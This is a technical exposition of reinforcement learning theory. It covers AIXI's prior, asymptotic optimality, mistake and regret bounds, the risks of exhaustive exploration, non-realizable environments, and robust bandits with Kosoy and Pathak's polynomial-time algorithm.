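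Pressing the button at step 0 is worthwhile because the button works with probability 25%, which gives an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pulling the lever. But after a failed press at step 100, the probability that the button will ever work is only 1/103. Another press is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent pulls the lever forever. If the button starts working at step 1,000, the agent misses half the available reward from then on, although it would have had to give up only one pull to check.

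### The choice of programming language

The prior depends on the universal machine. Translating programs from one language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits c, the length of an interpreter, so the weights change by a factor of at most about 2^c. An agent that only predicts receives the same data whatever it believes, so the data eventually outweigh this factor. But an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never get the data that would correct its prior.

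Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any policy, however poor, that keeps earning some reward (as summarised in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016). To build such a prior, one chooses a language with a very short program for an environment where any departure from that policy means zero reward forever.

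Suppose the agent in the workshop considers only two hypotheses: the repair kit works, or it wrecks the machine for good. The best policy earns 2.67 a day if the kit works, while running a Worn machine earns 1 a day in either case. Over a long run, an agent that gives the second hypothesis a probability above 62.5% never uses the kit, so it never gets evidence that the kit works.

The language also affects the intelligence measure of Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected reward under AIXI's prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that no useful theorem bounds how much the scores change with the language.

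### Acting optimally in the end

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal, with no deadline and no penalty for past mistakes. It has several versions. "Loss" here means the difference between the best value the agent could still achieve and the value of its own policy.

| Version | What tends to zero | Large mistakes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | the loss, with probability 1 | finitely many |
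| In mean | the expected loss | infinitely many, if they become ever less likely |
| Weak | the average loss so far, with probability 1 | infinitely many, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic computable policy is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. For any such policy, one can write an environment that computes the policy's next action, gives a reward of 0 for that action and gives a reward of 1 for any other. The policy then always receives 0, although a reward of 1 is available at every step.

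For computable discounting, they also show that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is strongly optimal. In an environment where "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0, a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches. It then fails in another environment that looks the same until the agent chooses "down" for one more long stretch, after which "down" pays 1.

A policy that uses random bits can be weakly optimal with a constant discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's policy normally acts as if the first listed environment that fits the history were the true one. At step t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. On average, about 14 bursts start in the first million steps and 28 in the first trillion, so exploration never ends but takes up less and less of the time. This policy is not computable either, because no algorithm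 can always find the first environment that fits.

More far-sighted agents can't achieve even this. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies at step 2t or later. To rule out delayed rewards, an agent has to keep exploring for periods as long as its lifetime so far, which sacrifices too much reward.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that randomness also makes strong optimality possible, using an agent called Inq. Inq considers experiments of every length and is more likely to carry out those it expects to be informative. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring tends to zero. The guarantee covers all computable environments, including random ones, provided the agent's effective horizon stays bounded. However, Inq needs a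 posterior over all these environments, so no computer can run it exactly.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is another name for posterior sampling, the method behind PSRL. Leike and colleagues' version needs no restarts, and the agent draws a new environment after each effective horizon. They prove that this is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, if every member has positive prior weight. It isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent can keep committing to experiments it would do better to abandon halfway.

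The regret is also sublinear under two further conditions:

- The environment is recoverable. An agent that behaves as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy can expect almost as much from then on as one that behaved well throughout. The difference must tend to zero as t grows.
- The discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

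With a constant discount factor, the horizon never grows, so the agent would have to recover faster and faster. Even ordinary environments without traps don't allow this. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t instead. The horizon, measured as the period that holds 90% of the remaining weight, then grows from about 4,600 steps at step one million to 46,000 at step 100 million. With such a growing horizon, every finite weakly communicating POMDP is recoverable.

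The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the agent can lose a lot of reward while it learns. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that always chooses the 0.99 arm has a regret of 10. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500.

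### Counting mistakes in arbitrary environments

Smaller classes allow a guarantee with a rate. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, consider N environments of any kind, one of which is the true one, and a constant discount factor γ. Their algorithm, MERL, repeats these steps:

1. It looks at the best policy for each remaining environment and finds the one on whose value two of these environments disagree most.
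2. If the disagreement is large, it follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward with both predictions. It discards an environment once the accumulated error is too large to be chance.
3. If the disagreement is small, it takes the best action for the first environment left on the list. This is nearly optimal, because all the remaining environments predict similar rewards.

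With high probability, the number of steps at which the agent's loss exceeds ε is at most of order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3},$$

ignoring logarithms. ε refers here to the plain discounted sum of rewards, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ). With 1,000 environments, γ = 0.99 and an allowed loss of 10% of the maximum, the formula gives 10 million steps. With the constants and logarithms from the proof and a failure probability of 1%, it becomes about 3 × 10^16.

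A lower bound in the same paper shows that some classes require a number of steps proportional to N. For a class with one environment per 100-bit string, the formula gives about 10^34 steps.

An agent can still have a finite bound on its mistakes in an infinite class of environments if the class is compact. Two environments count as close if every policy has nearly the same value in both after any history. Finitely many groups of close environments cover a compact class, and the number of groups replaces N in the bound. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, had already found optimistic agents that eventually act optimally in any finite or compact class. The class of all computable environments isn't compact, and no agent has a finite bound on its mistakes in it.

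Even a finite bound on mistakes can favour the wrong behaviour. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some classes of environments, the algorithm with the fewest mistakes would immediately enter a trap, where it earns little reward but never makes another mistake. They call this a failure of the mistake-counting criterion.

### Exploring until something goes wrong

Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that asymptotic optimality over all computable environments is dangerous. Suppose an agent often stands at the edge of a cliff but never jumps after a certain time. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the next jump and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never sees the difference, so it behaves the same way in both environments. It therefore misses the maximum reward forever in the second one and isn't asymptotically optimal there.

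A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since the agent would then have no reason to explore. The known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and Thompson sampling, explore this way even without that assumption.

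If each jump destroys the agent with probability 1%, it survives 500 jumps with probability 0.7% and infinitely many with probability zero. It can avoid destruction only if it eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally could destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for weakly optimal agents.

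The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, and an agent that explores rarely may survive for a very long time. The argument also assumes that the agent must do well even in an environment where the thousandth jump leads to paradise. A designer who can exclude such environments doesn't face the dilemma. For an agent that can't exclude them, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems fairly sensible.

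Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more. If its effective horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. These guarantees hold in all computable environments, whereas Kosoy's delegation theorem covers only a finite list of MDPs.

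### AIXItl and the cost of planning

Hutter also defined a computable agent, AIXItl, which chooses among programs of at most l bits that run for at most t operations per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before starting, AIXItl searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, that a program never overestimates its reward. At each step, it runs all the programs that have such a proof and takes the action with the highest estimate. By AIXI's standard, it is at least as good as any of these programs.

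This takes on the order of t·2^l operations per step. For l = 100, enough bits for only about twelve characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs. If t is a million, a computer doing 10^18 operations a second would need about 40 billion years for each step.

Another idea is to limit the running time of the environments in the prior, or to give slow ones less weight, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* observes that the resulting agents are typically computable but still intractable. A fast program can describe an environment, such as the clause environment, in which planning is NP-hard even if the agent considers no other hypothesis.

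Learning which program is right can also be hard, as in the noisy parity problem, which a short and fast program can describe.

### The search for a tractable simplicity prior

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy lists what a better prior would need:

- It gives more weight to environments with simpler descriptions.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the description.
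- If there are no traps, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn with a good regret bound.

Small MDPs and linear MDPs meet the computational requirements, but they can't capture a rich world, and priors over them usually don't favour simplicity. General programs can capture a rich world and allow priors that favour simplicity, but they don't meet the computational requirements. Kosoy suspects that limiting their running time doesn't help much, because time limits have little to do with how a program is built from parts. Most candidates are therefore restricted languages for building large environments out of small ones.

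Compositional polytope-MDPs have the clearest computational result of the candidates. This language can combine parts that don't interact and arrange processes in a hierarchy of time scales, and the best policy can be found in time polynomial in the length of the description. Separate parts make planning easier. If each of the factory's 30 machines had its own repair crew and didn't affect its neighbours, a planner could solve 30 problems with two states each instead of one with a billion. But the machines share one crew and do affect their neighbours, so combining separate parts can't describe the factory on its own. Kosoy lists regret bounds and further operations as open work.

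String machines build automata from diagrams, and some versions can express any program. The open question is how far to restrict them so that they are useful and tractable. Infra-Bayesian logic seems a natural language for hypotheses that specify the environment only partly, but in 2023 its full version still lacked a complete definition.

Kosoy also thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn with a prior of this kind. If so, a theory of how they generalise might reveal what the prior is. Kosoy gives this approach a lower priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could also make AI systems much more capable.

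## When the true environment is outside the agent's hypotheses

Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class. An agent with limited computing time can rarely count on that, even with a tractable simplicity prior.

### Why the truth is usually missing

To learn a class of hypotheses, an agent needs a feasible way to find a nearly optimal policy for each one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that this usually restricts the class to hypotheses the agent could also simulate. But the agent is a small part of the world and can't simulate all of it. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact MDP description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states.

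Even with more computing power, an agent can face an environment outside its hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so they don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

Even in simple games, an agent's hypotheses can leave out the other players. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails in every round, and Alice wins if they match. Alice assumes that Bob tosses a coin with some fixed, unknown bias. To do well against every such coin, she counts his past choices and plays the more common one. If Bob learns in the same way, neither player behaves like a coin with a fixed bias, so both are wrong about each other. Alice could add counting players to her hypotheses, but to do well against them she would need a strategy that outguesses them, and her hypotheses would not include that strategy either.

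The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad and natural class of strategies that includes a strategy able to learn the whole class. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in which agents consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that many such oracles exist and all the agents must use the same one, which in effect requires someone to have coordinated their designs. Kosoy and Pathak still list the problem as open.

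### Low regret inside the class, failure outside it

A regret bound over a broad class of environments doesn't ensure that an agent will do reasonably well outside that class, as a small example shows.

In one example, the agent knows that action X always earns 1 and action Y always earns 0. After each action it also sees a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect the reward. The hypothesis class contains every environment in which the probability of seeing a 1 depends only on the latest action, as in a bandit. One possible policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then plays X forever after the first departure from it.

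If a 1 has probability p after action Y, this policy plays Y for

$$\frac{2-p}{1-p+p^2}$$

steps on average, which is never more than 2.2. Its regret is therefore at most 2.2 in every environment of the class, however long the run. But if the true environment alternates between 0 and 1, the policy plays Y forever and earns nothing.

A larger hypothesis class still leaves out some simple environments. A POMDP with two states can produce the alternating sequence, so a policy with low regret in all small POMDPs can't fail on it. But the policy may fail on the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and so on) and a 0 elsewhere. The rule behind this sequence is simple, yet in every environment with finitely many states, the probability of producing it approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. Failing on one particular random-looking string would hardly matter,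 because the world is unlikely to produce it, but the world may well produce a sequence that follows a simple rule.

A Bayes-optimal agent avoids this particular mistake. If its actions don't influence the observations under every one of its hypotheses, and every finite sequence has positive probability, then it never plays Y, because playing X instead would raise its expected reward.

This protection disappears once some hypotheses allow actions to have delayed effects. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise that playing Y until step 1,000 will bring a large reward later. The promise is false. At step 1,000, a new message promises more for playing Y until step 10,000, and so on. The prior treats each promise as a separate hypothesis, so earlier lies don't count against the latest one, and the agent gives it a 50% chance of being true. If each Y at step t costs 1 and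 would bring 10 at step 10t, complying looks worthwhile as long as

$$0.5\times10\,\gamma^{9t}>1,$$

which holds until about step 0.18/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9999, that is about 1,800 steps, and the agent loses 16% of the total discounted reward. The share stays the same as γ approaches 1, even though none of the hypotheses contains a trap.

That prior is contrived, and AIXI's prior does better in at least one related case. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a predictor using a normalised version of AIXI's prior learns to predict the 0s in a sequence where every second bit is 0, even if no program can compute the other bits. But their result is about prediction, where rewards that depend on the agent's own actions can't influence what it does.

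### Competing with a class of policies

An agnostic guarantee requires no assumptions about the environment but uses a weaker benchmark. The agent must do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class, which may be much worse than the best possible policy.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reviews the standard results for bandits in which an adversary sets the rewards anew in each round. With A arms and T rounds, an agent can still achieve regret of order √(AT) compared with the best fixed arm. This is the same rate as in an ordinary bandit, so the agent loses almost nothing when the number of arms is moderate. With infinitely many arms, it needs some structure, such as rewards that are linear in the arm's features in every round.

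The comparison is modest because it uses only what another arm would have earned in each round, given the history up to that round. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The opponent copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects earns 1 in each round after the first, and cooperating in any one of those rounds would have earned it 0. It therefore has no regret, although it could have earned 3 per round by always cooperating.

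When an episode has many steps, agnostic learning can require far too much data. Suppose the class contains N policies, and each episode has H steps with A possible actions at each step. The agent could test every policy separately, which takes on the order of N·ln N/ε² episodes for an accuracy of ε. It could instead act at random and use the same episodes to evaluate all the policies. A random episode matches any given deterministic policy with probability A^(−H), so this takes about A^H·ln N/ε² episodes.

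With a million policies, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, testing each policy separately takes 1.4 billion episodes, while acting at random takes 1.4 million. With 50 steps, acting at random takes more than 10^18, so separate testing needs fewer episodes. In general, the number of episodes the agent needs grows either in proportion to the number of policies or exponentially with the number of steps. In the hidden combination lock, for example, the agent needs about N/2 attempts to find the right code among N possibilities.

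Kosoy and Pathak write that agnostic reinforcement learning is usually intractable in this statistical sense, and that good bounds exist only for very simple problems. Data are less of an obstacle in supervised learning, but the computation can still become intractable when the learner no longer assumes realizability.

### When an adversary chooses the dynamics

The situation is worse if the transition probabilities can change between episodes, as the visible combination lock shows. Suppose each position has two states, labelled 0 and 1. One state means that every move so far was correct, and the other means that the agent has made a mistake. If the labels' meanings are fixed across episodes, an optimistic agent opens a lock with 50 positions after about 100 episodes.

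If an adversary reassigns the meanings at random before each episode but keeps the code the same, the agent sees random labels whatever it does. The visible lock is now effectively a hidden one, and opening it takes on the order of 2^50 episodes. A simple fixed policy that enters the right code and ignores the labels would open the lock every time, so the agent's regret grows by 1 per episode until it finds the code.

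Appel and Kosoy cite a general theorem that regret against the best policy in hindsight can be exponential in the horizon. Agents can avoid exponential regret in special cases, but these require the environment to have a simple, complete description within each episode.

Another approach keeps the hypothesis class and adds a penalty to the bound for the class's errors. For example, the bound for linear MDPs grows with the environment's distance from linearity. These penalties typically depend on the largest error in any situation, but a realistic model is often accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong in others.

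### A simple agent in an arbitrary environment

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on the environment's complexity. Their agent acts in a single run without restarts and isn't given the run's length in advance. It summarises its history in a small set of states, using an update rule that the designer supplies, and treats these states as the states of an MDP.

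The agent learns by an optimistic version of Q-learning. After each step, it adjusts its value estimate for the latest state and action, using the reward and the discounted value of the next state. It counts how often it has tried each action and adds an amount of optimism that depends on the count. The discount factor rises over time, so the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

Instead of the environment's diameter, the guarantee uses the averaging time of a policy π. This is the smallest τ for which

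$$|\lambda_\pi(h,T)-\lambda_\pi|\le\frac{\tau}{T}$$

for every history h and every T. Here λ_π is the policy's long-run average reward, and λ_π(h,T) is its expected average over the next T steps. In the workshop, the best policy has an averaging time of 2.67, so a trial of 27 days measures its average to within 0.1 from any starting point.

The agent approaches its final performance in time polynomial in the number of its own states and the averaging time of the best policy it can represent. At first it competes only with policies that are quick to evaluate, and later with slower ones. Its final loss per step is at most a constant times the distortion, which measures how badly the agent's states predict the optimal discounted value.

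Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs $0.50, while slow service is free and finishes in each step with probability 1/2. The arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, but the agent's state records only whether a customer is present.

Two simpler agents start with slow service. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes it will stay the same. The other also tries fast service occasionally, but this hardly changes the longest of twelve service times, so the agent detects no benefit. Neither ever makes fast service its default. In simulations, the optimistic agent eventually learned that its own choices affect future arrivals and did better than both.

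The guarantee is weaker than "any environment" suggests. The averaging time has to cover every history, including those in which the agent has already fallen into a trap. In the two-door example, a policy that picks the good door therefore has an infinite averaging time, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will do as well as that policy. The designer also has to choose states with low distortion, which is hard to check in an environment nobody fully understands.

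### Hypotheses that specify only part of the environment

A household robot may predict its own movements well but not the behaviour of the people around it. In robust bandits, which the 2024 thesis calls imprecise bandits, a hypothesis can describe the robot's movements without specifying how the people will behave. For each arm x, a hypothesis h gives a credal set h(x), which is a closed, convex set of possible probability distributions over outcomes.

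An adversary first picks a true hypothesis h* from the class, without telling the learner. In each round:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from h*(x), possibly based on everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from this distribution and receives the reward r(x,y), where r is a known function.

The value of an arm is the expected reward it guarantees in the worst case, and the value of a hypothesis is that of its best arm:

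$$v_h(x)=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_P[r(x,y)]\;:\;P\in h(x)\,\big\},\qquad V_h=\max_x v_h(x).$$

Regret over T rounds compares the learner with this guaranteed value:

$$R_T=T\,V_{h^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\Big].$$

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability that the adversary can set anywhere between 40% and 70%, while arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 50%. The guaranteed average reward is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the learner has to average about 0.5. If A gives the reward 70% of the time, the learner can miss this and still have no regret under this hypothesis.

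Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the class also contains the hypothesis that A pays at least 60% of the time, the same guarantee applies to it, and the learner has to average at least about 0.6. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on the whole class therefore approaches or exceeds the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees.

This comparison avoids the exponential lower bound for adversarial dynamics because its benchmark is weaker. In the lock with changing labels, a hypothesis might let the adversary send the agent to either state after any move. No policy is guaranteed any reward under this hypothesis, so an agent that never opens the lock has no regret under it.

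### A polynomial-time algorithm

Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits with a computationally efficient learner. The arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, the balls can have any number of dimensions, and the reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome, and the adversary can choose outcomes in any way that satisfies those equations.

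For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome (y₁, y₂) lie in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be y₁ + y₂/2. The true hypothesis says that y₁ averages x/2 and leaves y₂ free. The adversary can then push y₂ down to the edge of the disc, so arm x guarantees

$$\frac{x}{2}-\frac12\sqrt{1-\frac{x^2}{4}}.$$

The best arm is x = 1, which guarantees 0.067. The learner knows the reward function but has to discover the equation.

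The equations must also stay away from the edge of the outcome ball, because a tiny error in the estimated equation there would greatly change what the adversary can do. For example, a line at distance 0.99 from the centre of the unit disc crosses it in a chord of length 0.28, but moving the line outwards by 0.01 shrinks the chord to a point.

The learner combines arm and outcome into one list, w = (1, x, y). The unknown equations confine the true averages of w to a flat subspace, which the learner has to find from noisy outcomes. It stores what it has seen in a matrix V, which starts as the identity matrix and plays the same role as Λ in LSVI-UCB. The number

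$$p_V(x,y)=w^{\top}V^{-1}w$$

measures how unfamiliar an outcome is. The points with p_V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, which grows in the directions where the learner has data. With λ equal to √T, rounded up, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It gives each arm the score

$$U(x)=\min_y\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\,p_V(x,y)\big]$$

and picks the arm with the highest score.

2. It plays this arm repeatedly and recomputes the average outcome ȳ after each of the n rounds so far.
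3. Once n·p_V(x,ȳ) reaches 1, it ends the block, adds n copies of w̄w̄ᵀ to V, where w̄ = (1, x, ȳ), and returns to step 1.

The penalty λp_V makes the score optimistic. A bad outcome counts for little if it is unlike anything the learner has seen, so the learner in effect assumes the adversary can't produce it. If the adversary does produce it, the block ends early and the ellipsoid grows in that direction.

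If the adversary keeps repeating itself, the blocks become longer. Suppose the squared length of w is 2 and the learner keeps seeing the same outcome on the same arm. The first block ends after one round. In the second, p_V is 2/3, so the block ends after two rounds. The next blocks last four rounds, then eight, and so on.

For the regret bound, Kosoy and Pathak show that, with high probability, the arm with the highest score satisfies

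$$V_{h^*}-r(x,y)\;\le\;\lambda\,p_V(x,y)+\frac{c^2}{4\lambda}$$

for every outcome y, where c grows only slowly with T. The stopping rule keeps n·p_V below about 4, so a block of n rounds has regret at most 4λ + nc²/(4λ). Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of V, which limits the number of blocks to about q·log₂(1+3T/q), where q is the number of entries in w. In the example q is 4, so there are at most 78 completed blocks in a million rounds. Adding up the blocks gives regret of order λ log T + T/λ, which is √T up to logarithms.

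Early stopping makes this rate possible. A simpler version of the algorithm uses blocks of fixed length T^(2/3), or 10,000 rounds in a run of a million. It may play a bad arm for a whole block before it reacts, and its regret is of order T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra with the improvement to √T. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

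Choosing the arm is the hard part of the computation, since the learner maximises over arms while the adversary minimises over outcomes. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation problem. This problem isn't convex, but it has only six quadratic constraints regardless of the dimension. A 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

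The constants are large, as in many earlier theorems. In the example, the bound exceeds the full range of the reward in every round until about a trillion rounds have passed.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

The shape of the two sets strongly affects how hard the computation is. Suppose the arms form a cube instead of a ball. A cube in n dimensions has only 2n faces but 2^n corners, and finding the best corner can be NP-hard.

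The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The arm assigns each vertex a number between −1 and 1. The outcome has one coordinate for each edge and one for the reward. The hypothesis sets each edge's coordinate to a small multiple of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. The outcome must lie in a ball of radius 1, so large differences leave the adversary less room to lower the reward. The best arm therefore gives every vertex −1 or 1 and cuts as many edges as possible. In a triangle, it separates one vertex from the other two and cuts two edges.

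This shows that planning is hard even when the learner knows the hypothesis. Learning is then hard too, by the same simulation argument as in the clause environment.

| Arms | Outcomes | Hypotheses | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | linear equations | fast | fast |
| simplex | ball | linear equations | fast | fast |
| cube | ball | linear equations | NP-hard | hard |
| ball | simplex | linear equations | NP-hard | hard |
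| ball | ball | outcome's coefficients depend on the arm | NP-hard | hard |
| groups of k vertices | graphs | a hidden group of k vertices | fast | hard |

A simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions. It causes no difficulty as a set of arms, because it has few corners and the learner can treat each corner as a separate arm. "Hard" means that no learner is computationally efficient in the sense defined earlier, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that is rarely wrong.

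In the last row, planning is easy but learning is not. The learner picks k of n vertices, and the adversary shows it a graph. The reward is the fraction of pairs of chosen vertices that the graph connects. Under each hypothesis, the graph connects every pair within a particular group of k vertices, and the adversary may connect or separate the other pairs. A planner that knows the hypothesis picks that group and earns a reward of 1.

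The adversary can take any graph that contains a clique of size k (k vertices that are all connected to each other) and show it to the learner in every round. The learner has seen the whole graph after the first round, but until it finds a clique of that size, it loses at least one pair's share of the reward in every round. Ten vertices form 45 pairs, so if k is 10, it loses at least 1/45 per round. Finding cliques is NP-hard, so a fast learner with low regret would imply NP = RP. A planning oracle therefore isn't enough to make robust bandits tractable.

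### Broader classes without fast algorithms

Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm covers a special case of the class in the 2024 thesis, where Kosoy treats the problem as a zero-sum game between agent and adversary. The thesis allows many other shapes for the sets of arms and outcomes, and lets the outcome's coefficients in the equations depend on the arm. Its algorithm is optimistic and also has regret of order √T, but Kosoy didn't bound the computing time. Under the same assumption, no fast algorithm can cover the whole class, because it includes the NP-hard cases.

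Appel and Kosoy adapt the decision-estimation coefficient to arbitrary classes of partial hypotheses. In their version, a hypothesis is hard to rule out if it allows nearly everything the current estimate predicts, even if it also allows much else. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but together they determine which classes permit regret of order T^(1−α) for some α > 0.

The result also covers robust versions of small MDPs with restarts, in which the adversary chooses each transition from a set of allowed distributions. The regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. With S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10, this bound falls to 10% of the largest possible total reward after 3.2 million episodes, ignoring constants. An earlier bound of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3) reaches the same level after 80 million episodes. For an ordinary MDP of this size, the main term of the UCBVI bound reaches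 it after 80,000, so by these bounds, allowing an adversary multiplies the number of episodes needed by 40.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. A polynomial-time algorithm does achieve √T regret when the agent can see the adversary's choices. That assumption is reasonable in a board game, but less so when the "adversary" stands for everything about the world that the agent can't model.

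### Touching the hot stove

Robust regret bounds still permit some strange behaviour. In a variant of the earlier example, where the agent plays Y while its observations alternate, the agent loses 10 each time it sees a 1. It also loses 1 each time it plays Y but nothing when it plays X, and its actions don't affect the observations. The hypotheses are robust bandits, each of which limits the probability of a 1 in every round.

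If a hypothesis keeps this probability below 99%, the alternating pattern soon breaks, and the agent stops playing Y after at most about 200 steps on average. If a hypothesis allows 99% or more, the adversary can make the agent lose at least 9.9 per step by showing almost nothing but 1s, whereas alternating would make it lose only 6, including the loss from playing Y. Playing Y while the pattern holds therefore adds almost nothing to the worst-case loss under any hypothesis, and the agent's regret stays low. But in an environment that does alternate, the agent loses 1 more per step than it needs to, forever.

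A critic can illustrate the same point with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. The agent prepares for the worst in everything it can't predict. If the sun then comes out and it finds a coin in its pocket, it is better off than its hypotheses guaranteed, so it could touch the stove again without violating its regret bound. But this good luck shouldn't affect what the agent has already learned about stoves.

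More detailed hypotheses reduce the problem. Consider again the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position, and suppose the class includes the hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 0. Under this hypothesis, an adversary that shows a 1 everywhere else causes the agent a loss of 6.67 per step. If the agent had the habit of playing Y on the square-free sequence, the adversary could produce that sequence instead and raise the loss to 7.08 per step. The habit would then add 0.41 per step to the regret, so a policy with low regret can't have it. The agent gets this protection even if no hypothesis fully describes the sequence. But nobody knows how detailed the hypotheses must be to give similar protection in the real world.

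An agent can be given hypotheses such as "the stove burns, and the average loss from everything else is at most c", but they must specify the period over which the loss is averaged. A fixed window fails if good and bad periods keep getting longer. Averaging over the agent's whole life makes the hypothesis depend on how long that life is, which can make it impossible to learn. For example, suppose a hypothesis says that a stove will burn the agent for half its life and then turn things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life being burned.

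Kosoy accepts that the regret bound alone doesn't rule out touching the stove, but replies that natural algorithms wouldn't do it. An optimistic algorithm follows a good policy for some hypothesis that still fits the data. If that policy includes no pointless actions, the algorithm would touch the stove only if one of these hypotheses implied a benefit. Kosoy also looked for a stronger formal requirement that would exclude this behaviour, but didn't find a satisfactory one. With a sufficiently rich prior, there may always be some hypothesis under which touching the stove helps in an unseen way, so occasional exploration may be unavoidable.

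The critic replies that good luck elsewhere removes a guarantee about something the agent has already learned. This differs from ordinary exploration, in which any learner will make a few harmful mistakes.

Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm fits Kosoy's description. Its scores depend on which outcomes look possible, not on whether the agent has earned more than its guaranteed value, so a lucky streak doesn't lead it to pick a worse arm. But this follows from the algorithm's design, not from the regret bound, and another algorithm with the same bound might still pick a worse arm after a lucky streak.
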